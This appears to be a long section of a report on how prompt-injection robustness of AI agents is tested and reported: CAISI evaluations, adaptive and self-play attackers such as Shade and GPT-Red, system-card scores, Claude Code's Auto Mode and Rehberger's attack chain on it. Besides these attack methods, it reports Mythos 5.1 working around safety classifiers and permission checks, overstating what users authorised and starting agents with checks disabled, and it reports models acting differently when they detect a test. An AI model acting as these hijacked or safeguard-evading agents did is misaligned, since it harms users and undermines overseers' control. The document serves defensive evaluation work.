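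In the same study, the increase from 57% to 80% over 25 tries came from repetition alone. CAISI's staff had first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and extending the software. They added more serious goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending out all of a user's files, and often succeeded with those too.

CAISI then used hijacking tests to compare models from different countries. Its parent agency, NIST, published the results in September 2025 as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading US models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

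The announcement gives this ratio without the rates behind it. Rates of 60% and 5% would produce the same ratio as 6% and 0.5%, but an operator would react very differently to the two pairs. The announcement also quotes the US Commerce Secretary, who presents the findings as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. This political use is a good reason to want an independent group to repeat the measurement, though it doesn't make the measurement wrong.

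CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines fixed and adaptive tests of another Chinese model, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI first collected 31 public attacks. For each model, malicious task and route of attack, it used a development set to choose the most effective attack, then measured that attack on separate test scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then ran an automated attacker that tailors its attempts to each model, and this test did show differences between them. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other downloadable models but fewer than the closed US models. The test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, with five runs per model, so the ranking might change with other tasks or routes. CAISI tested the US models with their companies' additional safeguards switched on and the downloadable models without any. That matches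 what customers would get if they ran the downloadable models themselves, but the safeguards may explain as much of the gap between the two groups as the models do.

### Stronger attackers in late 2026

Kurakin and colleagues' November 2026 study uses a swarm of attacking agents. The agents work in teams, each starting with a different general strategy. They test candidate attacks on the target, consult a ranking of the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another. When an attack succeeds, the system adds it to a library of strategies for later runs.

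The targets worked through 100 artificial scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a usually harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the injected text tries to make it record somebody's vital signs. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model may refuse a dangerous action because it recognises the danger, even if it cannot tell whose instructions it should follow. They add that a series of harmless steps can amount to an attack.

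The swarm's strongest configuration broke even the most robust models. Every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. Three downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, did particularly badly, although GLM-5.3's predecessor had withstood all 31 of CAISI's public attacks. The four Gemini versions ran without the protections Google normally places around them.

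These rates measure how reliably a model ignores instructions from the wrong source. They probably overstate how often an attacker could cause direct harm, since a model that follows an instruction to record vital signs might still refuse to transfer money. But they are a better guide to risk than a near-zero score on familiar malicious requests, because a model could get that score by learning what such requests look like.

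A capable attacker can still miss weaknesses if it keeps returning to whatever worked first. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which a general adaptive attacker failed in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to a single family of techniques failed in only 36%. The general attacker could have used the same techniques, so it evidently left many of them unexplored.

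Damianakis and Psounis built an attacker that works through a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection, then revises the attempts that fail. They count both the scenarios in which the attacker succeeds and how many of the 34 broader techniques work at least once. On AgentDojo, their attacker broke an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B in more than 70% of scenarios and succeeded with over 90% of the techniques. No rival attacker succeeded with more than 65% of the techniques. Counting techniques favors their attacker, because it searches the same list that they use for scoring. Even so, a developer learns more from seeing many kinds of failure than from one technique that works in every scenario.

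### Shade, a commercial attacker

Few developers build all their own attackers. Many buy tests from Gray Swan, the company behind the two competitions, which sells an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan says Shade uses adversarial language-model agents, and that customers run it against their models, agents and filters in the setting where they plan to use them. In *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*, Gray Swan promises to shorten testing "from months to minutes". These are the seller's own claims, and Gray Swan profits from selling both the tests and a filter that blocks attacks.

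The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such test in more detail. Gray Swan trained Shade on various red-teaming strategies, including techniques from its competitions. For the test, Gray Swan collected 85 records of real coding and personal-assistant agents at work. Each record had a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text of any length, and a malicious goal that the agent could carry out in one turn. Gray Swan replayed each record on the new model up to that place, inserted text written by Shade, and checked whether the model carried out the goal.

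The report gives two reasons for caution. First, a model may behave oddly when it has to continue a record that another model began. Kurakin and colleagues avoid this problem by having each target generate its own steps up to the injection. Second, Gray Swan trained this attacker against Claude models, so it may be better at exploiting their weaknesses than those of other models. Models whose developers have used Shade to improve them could instead have an advantage, because they have already been exposed to this attacker's methods.

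Anthropic is one of the developers that use Shade. According to VentureBeat, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment with reasoning switched on. When Anthropic's safeguards were active, the rate was 2.09%.

### The budget as part of the result

The number of attempts, the most obvious part of an attacker's budget, varies enormously between methods. One well-known gradient attack sends about 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise a 20-token text. The search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 attempts to break an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 to break GPT-5 Mini.

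Those medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded. The published median for GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting was 73.5 attempts, but the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios, so the median across all scenarios must be more than 800. A curve showing the share of scenarios broken after each number of attempts includes the unsuccessful ones.

More attempts also help less if they all belong to one search. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, and they suspect that several parallel searches would do better than one long one. An attacker with 800 attempts might therefore do better to run eight separate searches of 100 attempts each.

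The attacker's access to information also matters. For the filters, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the filter's confidence score, which showed whether a rewording had helped. Outsiders seldom get this score from a commercial product. Damianakis and Psounis reveal less about the target's defences, but their attacker knows the user's exact task and sees the agent's tool calls and replies after each attempt. They call this threat model deliberately permissive and say their numbers do not estimate the risk in real use.

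Attackers given the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computing time, because some need lengthy training first. Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers given equal computing time. By their figures, which include training, one attempt takes 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor with their own attacker and 2.9 to 14.5 seconds with the three others. At those rates, a thousand attempts would take about ten minutes with their attacker and between 48 minutes and four hours with the others.

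Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power. They argue that a defence is not secure if a few days of computing can break it, because anybody can rent that much. This is reasonable for deciding whether a defence works at all. But PIGuard raised the number of attempts from 13 to 46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an operator may still benefit from such an increase if each failed attempt on the live system is another chance to notice the attacker.

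Skill is the hardest part of the attacker's budget to state, and no agreed unit exists for measuring it in humans. For an automated attacker, the nearest equivalent is the name and version of the attacking model. Kurakin and colleagues' results show that the outcome depends strongly on which model is used.

### Whether only adaptive tests are informative

Nasr and colleagues argue that small fixed tests give a false sense of security and that a defence evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence. GPT-5 Mini's results support this argument, since an operator who saw only the 0% for stored attacks would have had no reason to expect the 75%.

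The main objection to adaptive attackers is that other researchers can seldom check the results. Kurakin and colleagues report that almost nobody can rerun these attackers on a new model, because the attackers' creators withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. The one open attacker they could reproduce, Siren, rarely succeeded even against an earlier generation of models. Damianakis and Psounis have since released their code and attacks, but publication solves the problem only for a while, because developers can train their models on whatever is public.

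Adaptive attackers also make it harder to compare models. In a fixed test, every model faces the same texts, but an adaptive attacker writes different ones for each model and may happen to search well against one and badly against another. Scores from different years are even harder to compare. If an agent's attack success rate rises from 5% to 20%, the agent may have become weaker or the attacker may have become stronger.

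These objections concern the precision of adaptive tests and don't make a low score on a fixed test any more reassuring. A fixed test is enough if its attacks break the agent. If they fail, an adaptive test is needed, and its result applies only to attackers of about the same strength and budget. If the adaptive attacks also fail, the evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

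## Developers' own test reports and attacks on their live products

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing how it trained and tested the model. Some cards now give attack success rates for prompt injection, and many customers have little other evidence when they choose an agent. But each company decides which attackers to use, how many tries to allow and which settings to report, so the figures are harder to compare than they look.

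Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 spends about nine pages on prompt injection, covering an external benchmark, coding, computer use and browsing. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology, while only vetted users can get Mythos. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself and generally took figures for competitors' models from public leaderboards or the competitors' own publications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out two days later, covers prompt injection in about two pages.

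Newer models replaced both within eleven weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A customer who looks up a score may therefore be reading about a model the product no longer uses.

### Scores from recent tests

The table shows how much the tests differ. Anthropic published the browser results for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports the computer-use results for Opus 4.6. Schneier quotes the Opus 5 card's comparison with other companies' models. The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Where the last column has a single figure, it is unclear whether the product's extra safeguards were on.

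| Model | Attacker and setting | Tries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's adaptive attacker, browser | 1 | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use with reasoning on | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
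| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | Indirect injection test in OpenAI's card | unknown | 2.87% |

The three models on Gray Swan's benchmark can be compared because the test and the number of tries were the same. Opus 5 failed a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap too large to dismiss. Its 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5 may not mean much, though. The Decoder reports scores on this benchmark of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, so chance or safeguards may have moved the score by 0.2 points.

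Comparing one model with and without safeguards in the same test is also useful. In the browser test, Anthropic's improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 13.8% to 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5. The two models were nearly equal with the safeguards on, so a customer gained more from the safeguards than from choosing the better model. An older set of safeguards had lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%. However, Anthropic used its own attacker in these tests, and the new safeguards might be less effective against an attacker their designers had never worked with.

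Comparing results from different tests is rarely safe. In the browser test, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but Anthropic counted every attempt separately. The 1.4% corresponds to roughly 30 to 45 successes in a few thousand attempts. Those successes could all have come from one environment, or the attacker could have succeeded at least once in most environments. The Opus 4.6 figure is much higher because it measures the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts.

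The setting matters just as much. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards. In computer use, with reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise this model with the 0% rate or warn about it with the 78.6% rate, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing both. With safeguards, the computer-use rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. These two computer-use rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If the test was that small, the safeguards reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack by only three.

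OpenAI's figures give the share of attacks that the model resisted, not the share that succeeded. Cross reports 99.99% for GPT-6 Sol against direct injection. Against indirect injection, Cross reports 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Cross took the indirect figures from a blog's reading of OpenAI's system card and does not say who or what the attacker was or how many tries it had, so Sol's 2.87% failure rate cannot be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5. If 2.87% is a rate per attempt and all scenarios are equally hard, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 35% of the time. If the same few scenarios fail every time and the others never do, that chance would remain 2.87%.

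Cross considers the gap between 99.99% and 97.13% the main danger for agents. Indirect attacks may well be harder to resist, as they were in the 2025 Challenge, but the gap between the two tests measures that difference only if the attacks in both are equally strong. Cross also says the first test covers commands in retrieved data as well as commands from users, so the two tests may not cleanly separate direct from indirect injection.

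The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older comparison that includes Google. A set of "very strong" attacks from Gray Swan broke Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. Rates for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so these results are a poor guide to its current agents.

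Opus 4.5's single-try attack success rate was 0.5% in the Injection Arena, 2.5% on replayed attacks, 4.7% on Gray Swan's very strong attacks and 8.0% in the browser. The highest rate is 16 times the lowest because the tests used different attackers, settings and rules for what counts as a success.

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looks at the automated audits in the card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal signals found that in 43% of the audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes as a result, or even in which direction. The audits cover behaviour in general,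 so they don't show whether the problem affects injection scores.

### The commissioned test of Auto Mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a programmer's computer, where one wrong command can delete files or send them to a stranger. It used to ask the user to approve such commands. Auto Mode replaces these requests with a classifier, a program that checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. Another check scans incoming material for injections and warns the model about them. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on most plans for individuals and small teams would use Auto Mode from 14 August.

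Anthropic mainly argued that manual approval no longer protected people, who were approving 97% of requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine request partway through. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. Auto Mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, letting 116 through. Programmers with real files have more to lose than testers in an artificial project, so they might block more than 13.6%. But the difference is so large that Auto Mode is very likely safer than habitually approving requests.

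Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection using the 72 scenarios mentioned earlier. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and tested each one ten times. The attacks came from a search for weaknesses in Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the published comparison, so they were new to every model in the comparison. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data, financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

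No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed in 5.83% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs also ran both products without permission checks. Without them, the Claude models failed in 0.09% of runs on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 19.03%.

Without checks, the three Claude models failed in 0.09% of runs, which amounts to two failures in 2,160 runs if each model had 720. Auto Mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the zero is mainly a result for the models and hardly tests the classifier. OpenAI's reviewer had many more attacks to stop, and it reduced the number that succeeded from about 137 to 42. The test Anthropic commissioned is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's safeguard works than that Anthropic's does.

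Anthropic's announcement also describes a harder test of the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so it would not expect the classifier to miss 7% of attacks in ordinary traffic. The 7% figure is still more informative than the zero about what happens once an agent has been misled.

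According to Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said at a conference shortly before the announcement that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". In the written announcement, Anthropic claims only that Auto Mode reduces risk for most users, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Conflicts of interest in commissioned tests

A company that pays for a test of its own product has an interest in the result, but some details of the Auto Mode test reduce that concern. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, so it could not have trained its models on them. Attacks developed against one Claude model should, if anything, work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, because models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. Anthropic also disclosed that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer since the test, which could change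 the comparison.

Trajectory Labs used its own simple browser connection for both products, without the safeguards in the two companies' official browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of all the protections a customer would have. Readers can easily miss that caveat beside a chart of zeros in an announcement about a product's new default setting.

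Selective publication is probably a bigger danger than a rigged test. A company can commission several tests and publish only the flattering ones, and outsiders cannot tell how many it withheld. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. A developer could remove the doubt by announcing each test in advance and committing to publish the result.

Interests also overlap in work that looks independent. The Injection Arena paper by Dziemian and colleagues has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the US and UK government institutes. Hiding the models' names helped protect the ranking, but the co-authors' employers could still have influenced which scenarios and criteria the competition used.

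### Rehberger's attack on Auto Mode

Johann Rehberger published the attack on 26 August 2026, twelve days after Auto Mode became the default. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how it worked. The user asks the agent to summarize a web page. The page appears to be an archive of records, but the usual way of reading it fails, so the agent downloads the files instead. One of them is an unfamiliar program, which the agent refuses to run. It writes its own program to read the records, and that program runs a hostile file that Rehberger had hidden among the downloads.

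Rehberger had counted on the refusal, because the agent's safety training steered it away from the supplied program and towards the trap. The hostile code only opened the computer's calculator, which researchers customarily do to show that they could have run any code. In another version, it started a second copy of Claude Code, which had its own access to tools and wrote files into the user's home folder.

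In a few runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the hostile program, but Auto Mode blocked the command. Willison points out that the classifier had allowed the program to start and then prevented the agent from ending it. A test that counted only successful injections would not have revealed this failure.

Across its versions, the attack succeeded in ten of the 15 runs that Crosley lists. If the versions count as one attack, the true success rate probably lies between about 38% and 88%. Rehberger describes the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", which seems right.

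Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic sees Auto Mode as a convenience, with a classifier that catches what it can but guarantees nothing. That position is consistent with the caution at the end of the August announcement but hard to reconcile with the chart of zeros in the same document. The Next Web reported soon afterwards that Anthropic had not publicly addressed the finding.

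### How both results can be correct

Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, argues that the commissioned test measured something narrower than most readers would assume. No attack in one company's collection broke the product, but as explained earlier, that result puts no limit on how often an attack designed for this product could succeed.

Heaton calls the 72 attacks "known", which is slightly unfair because neither Anthropic nor the tested models had seen them. More importantly, the attacks came from a search against Opus 4.7, so the commissioned test was a fixed test for Opus 5. Rehberger's attack was adaptive because Rehberger could watch what Opus 5 did in Auto Mode and build the next step around it.

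The two tests may concern different types of attack. Willison reports a reader's objection that Rehberger's attack is not a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows an instruction from the website. The agent makes every decision itself, in an environment that Rehberger arranged. Willison agrees and calls it an attack through a confused environment. If so, it would have got past both a perfect defence against injected instructions and a perfectly accurate injection test.

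The classifier had little chance of stopping the chain because it checks tool calls, and each call was a reasonable thing for a coding agent to do, such as fetching a page, unpacking an archive or writing a short program. A classifier strict enough to block all of them would make the agent useless. Rehberger concludes that the real protection has to come from outside the model, by running the agent in an isolated environment with limited network access and no access to passwords or keys.

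### What live products reveal

The designers of a simulated scenario choose the agent's tools, and they normally provide one place for the attacker's text and one forbidden action for the judge to look for. On a real computer, Rehberger could use whatever was there, including the behaviour of ordinary software that nobody had thought of as part of the agent. Designers cannot include such a weakness in a scenario until somebody has noticed it.

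EchoLeak, an earlier example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Cross explains that an outsider could send an email with hidden text, which Copilot would process in the background and then pass confidential data to the outsider without a click or approval from the recipient. The weakness depended on Copilot having access to both emails from outsiders and the company's private files.

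Such connections make it hard to say where an attack ends. Cross describes simulations in which OpenAI's testers found injections that an agent copied into its email replies, files and chat messages, where other agents could read them. A test of one agent with one mailbox would record one successful attack and miss its spread.

Weaknesses can also lie in the software around the model. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. According to Cross, the flaws were in how the framework turned the model's output into tool calls, and they allowed a prompt injection to run unauthorised code. Switching to a more robust model would not have removed the flaws, and the model's system card scores would not have revealed them.

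AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a 2026 attack that ran hostile code through both Claude Code and Codex in their standard automatic modes when a user asked them to check somebody else's software for security problems. The attack needed no unusual extensions or settings, so it exposes more people than one that does. This is particularly awkward because the people most likely to ask for such a check already suspect that the software is unsafe.

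Users also change the defaults. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A test of the product with its default settings therefore covers only some of the installations in use. Auto Mode suspends the broadest standing rules while it is on, which is a good argument for it, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

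Agents in live use can get around their safeguards even when no attacker is present. Anthropic reports in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. An attacker who could make a task seem to require such a workaround might provoke it much more often, but Anthropic's monitoring figures cannot show whether that is possible.

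### Bug bounties and incident records

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in a product. Its great advantage over most attack campaigns is that outsiders test the real product with its real settings. A single report with a working demonstration proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can fix it before a criminal finds it. Incident records collect known attacks and flaws, and can show which kinds of access made the damage possible. Operators learned from EchoLeak, for instance, to worry about an assistant that reads both outsiders' email and private documents.

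Neither source can supply a failure rate for the agent, because nobody counts the unsuccessful attacks. Ten successful attacks reported in a month could come from 50 attempts or 50 million. The number of reports can double because the agent has become more vulnerable, it has gained users, rewards have risen or researchers have started using better tools. It can fall because researchers have lost interest. A product may have no reports because it is secure or because nobody has looked for flaws.

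The records also depend on what a company accepts as a flaw. Crosley reports that Anthropic closed Rehberger's submission as "Informative", a label for reports that a company finds useful but does not intend to treat as vulnerabilities. A count of confirmed vulnerabilities in Claude Code would therefore leave out an attack that worked in 10 of 15 runs. Anthropic's decision is consistent, since it never promised that Auto Mode would be a security barrier. But a company that promises less will have fewer official vulnerabilities, even if its agent behaves no better than others.

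Incident records also omit successful attacks that nobody notices. The Injection Arena rewarded attacks that stayed hidden from the user, and participants still found thousands of them. In real use, many such attacks would never be recorded. The recorded cases probably overrepresent clumsy attacks, attacks with large visible losses, and demonstrations by researchers who wanted publicity.

Press accounts of these records often mix in other kinds of incidents and statistics. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, then describes a $40 million theft from the company Step Finance, while acknowledging that no AI agent was involved. An average cost per breach also doesn't measure how often breaches happen. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) mentions an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks and an AI agent that broke into more than 600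 firewalls. In those cases the AI was the attacker, so they don't show how well commercial agents resist manipulation.

Developers could calculate real rates from their own logs, because they know how often people use their agents. Anthropic's figure of 0.01% is such a rate, though it counts only the misconduct that the monitoring caught. The Auto Mode announcement also compares sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. The difference may mean that Auto Mode prevents harm, but people who chose manual approval may also have been doing riskier work, and the flagging may have picked up different kinds of session in the two modes. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could be far lower.

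### Commercial ratings of agents

Some companies publish security ratings that cover many products at once. The AI Risk Quadrant for the second quarter of 2026 rated 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Tech Times reported it in June under the headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". That wording suggests that each agent was tested with a hostile document and that 11% withstood it.

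The article describes no such test. According to the article, the review scored each agent on how many ways an attacker can reach it, how much damage it could do if hijacked, and what defences it has. A reviewer can assess these from a product's design and permissions without attacking anything. The 11% is the share of agents in the rating's "Fortified Leaders" category and is not based on an attack success rate.

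Even as a rating, the 11% covers only agents that are both widely exposed to attackers and strongly defended, so the other 89 agents would not necessarily fail. An agent that reads almost nothing from outsiders is not exposed enough to qualify, but it might be the safest of the hundred.

The rating can still help an operator judge potential damage without running an attack, because that damage depends on what an agent can read, change and send, which the operator can find out from its permissions. The review rated coding and computer-use agents as the riskiest because they combine wide access with exposure to outside material and have the thinnest defences. The judgements about access and exposure follow from what the products are for, but the one about defences is a prediction of how they would perform. In the Injection Arena, where the models ran without filters, coding agents had the lowest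 attack success rate of the three settings.

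## Retraining agents on the attacks found

When an attack campaign breaks an agent, the developer can use the successful attacks to repair it. In adversarial training, the developer shows the model these attacks again and rewards it for ignoring them and finishing the user's task. The model may then learn to resist manipulation in general, or only to recognise the attacks it trained on. It may also learn to stop working whenever something looks suspicious.

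### The repair cycle

Suppose testers have collected 200 CVs that make the recruiter's agent send an applicant's details outside the company. A full repair has six steps:

1. The testers record each break, including what the agent read and did.
2. The developer groups the breaks by cause. The 200 CVs might rely on only three techniques.
3. The developer changes the model or its safeguards. Retraining may help against all three techniques, but if the agent never needs to write to outsiders, blocking such emails is simpler and more reliable.
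4. The developer replays the old attacks. If they still work, the repair has failed.
5. Attackers look for new ways to break the repaired agent.
6. The developer checks that the agent still scores ordinary CVs properly.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of this kind for an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf in the Atlas web browser. An automated attacker tests each draft attack in a simulator and receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over theirs. In one attack it found, the user has a malicious email in their inbox and asks the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

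OpenAI retrained the model on the new class of attacks, gave the new version to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. The account gives no success rates from before and after these changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much they helped. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Old and new attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for similar retraining at Google DeepMind. The researchers tested whether text hidden in an email or calendar entry could make Gemini send out private data, such as a passport number from earlier in the conversation. To prepare training data for Gemini 2.5, they generated a wide range of conversations and used automated attackers to find injections that worked in them. They added a warning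 to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. Training on these responses taught the model to do the same without the warning.

Shi and colleagues left some tools out of the training data to test whether the benefit of retraining would extend to them. At first it seemed to. In conversations that used five tools absent from Gemini 2.5's training, attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They then used three automated attackers to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which each attacker's best text obtained a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar.

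| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over rewordings | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model writes, another criticises | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random word fragments added to a request | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but much of that drop came from the attacker that adds random fragments, whose text a model can presumably learn to spot. The tree search still worked almost as well as before against the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues say that without the fresh attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The two models also differ in much besides this training, so the table does not isolate the training's effect.

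In the worst case, adding the warning to the prompt did more than the retraining. It lowered the tree search's success rate with the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. On Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had held the rate to 10.8%. But the warning tells the model not to reveal private information after reading outside material, which would hinder a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent.

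Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability from adversarial training, and cite Gemini 2.5's score on a public leaderboard, which matched those of other top models. The score is weak evidence for this claim. A direct test would compare the same model with and without the training on tasks that need tools.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Attacks from human testers, or from a few automated methods, make a small training set that a model can quickly overfit. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe OpenAI's attempt to remove that limit with an attacking model that improves alongside its targets. The method is called self-play. In each round:

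1. Software selects a scenario, one of several defending models, a place where an outsider could insert text, and a goal such as leaking data or deleting a directory.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the text until it is ready to submit a final version.
3. Automated checks reject attacks that break the threat model, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach.
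4. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
5. Training rewards GPT-Red if the attack succeeds, and rewards the defender if it resists and also completes the user's task.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Using several defenders keeps it from specialising in one defender's quirks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this type, and keeps the model for internal use.

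By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). AgentDojo's stored attacks had never worked on GPT-5.5. In a replica of the Injection Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

The human figure of 13% is surprisingly low, since participants in the original competition broke 35% of scenarios even on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. The 13% therefore probably isn't the share of scenarios that the whole crowd broke on GPT-5.1. It may count something narrower, such as one human attack per scenario. That reading fits Wallace and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack. If the reading is correct, much of GPT-Red's lead comes from being able to test and revise its attacks.

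GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real product, an office vending machine at OpenAI run by an agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red developed its attack in a simulation where it could see the agent's tool calls, then used it on the live machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. An outside attacker would need a similarly close simulation to practise on.

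### What retraining with GPT-Red changed

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and had trained several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. OpenAI reports that on its hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attacks that imitate the agent's own reasoning. These worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, GPT-Red's direct injections now succeed in 0.05% of attempts.

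OpenAI also found that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. GPT-5.6 Sol resists more than 97% of attacks in several of OpenAI's own indirect injection tests. A saturated test is of little use for retraining a model, because adversarial training needs attacks that still work. This was one of OpenAI's reasons for building a stronger attacker.

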